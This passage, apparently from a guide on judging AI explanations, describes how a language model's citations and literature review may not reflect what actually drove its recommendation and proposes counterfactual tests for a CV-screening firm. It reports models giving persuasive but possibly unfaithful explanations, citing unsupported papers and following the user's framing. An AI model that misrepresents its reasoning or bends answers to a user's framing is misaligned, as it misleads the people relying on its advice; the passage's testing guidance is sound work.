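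Without a comparison, a good explanation may do harm. *Follow the Norm* found that the reversed models gave especially clear and consistent explanations. It warns that such explanations are harder to contest than vague or contradictory ones, which at least look unreliable, and that they may persuade people whether or not they are right.

### Sources that a model cites

A list of references can make a model's answer look even more authoritative. Suppose the CV firm's head of recruitment asks a language model whether to train the screening tool on managers' ratings. The model recommends doing so and writes a literature review citing six papers in support. A reader can check whether the papers exist and whether they support the sentences that cite them. Both checks are worth making because unsupported citations were among the most common errors when researchers had a language model write model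 cards.

Neither check shows that the model based its recommendation on the papers. It might have leaned towards ratings because the question mentioned them first, then written a review to match. The models in Adas and colleagues' tests followed the user's framing in a similar way.

Some systems search for papers before they answer, and a log can confirm the order. The papers could therefore have influenced the answer, but the answer may not depend on them.

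The firm can apply the same test as before, with the sources as the factor that changes:

- Ask the question again, but say that the firm is thinking of dropping ratings. If the model now recommends dropping them and cites six other papers, the wording of the question probably decided the answer.
- Ask for a recommendation without any sources. If it is the same, the model may not have needed the papers to reach it.
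- Supply summaries of the six papers with their findings reversed, in a test that nobody will mistake for real advice. If the recommendation does not change, the findings probably had little influence on it.

A recommendation that fails these tests could still be right. Six sound studies are reasons to use ratings whether or not the model relied on them. But the firm would have to judge those studies itself and search for contrary ones, because the model's review would not show whether or how the model had weighed the evidence.
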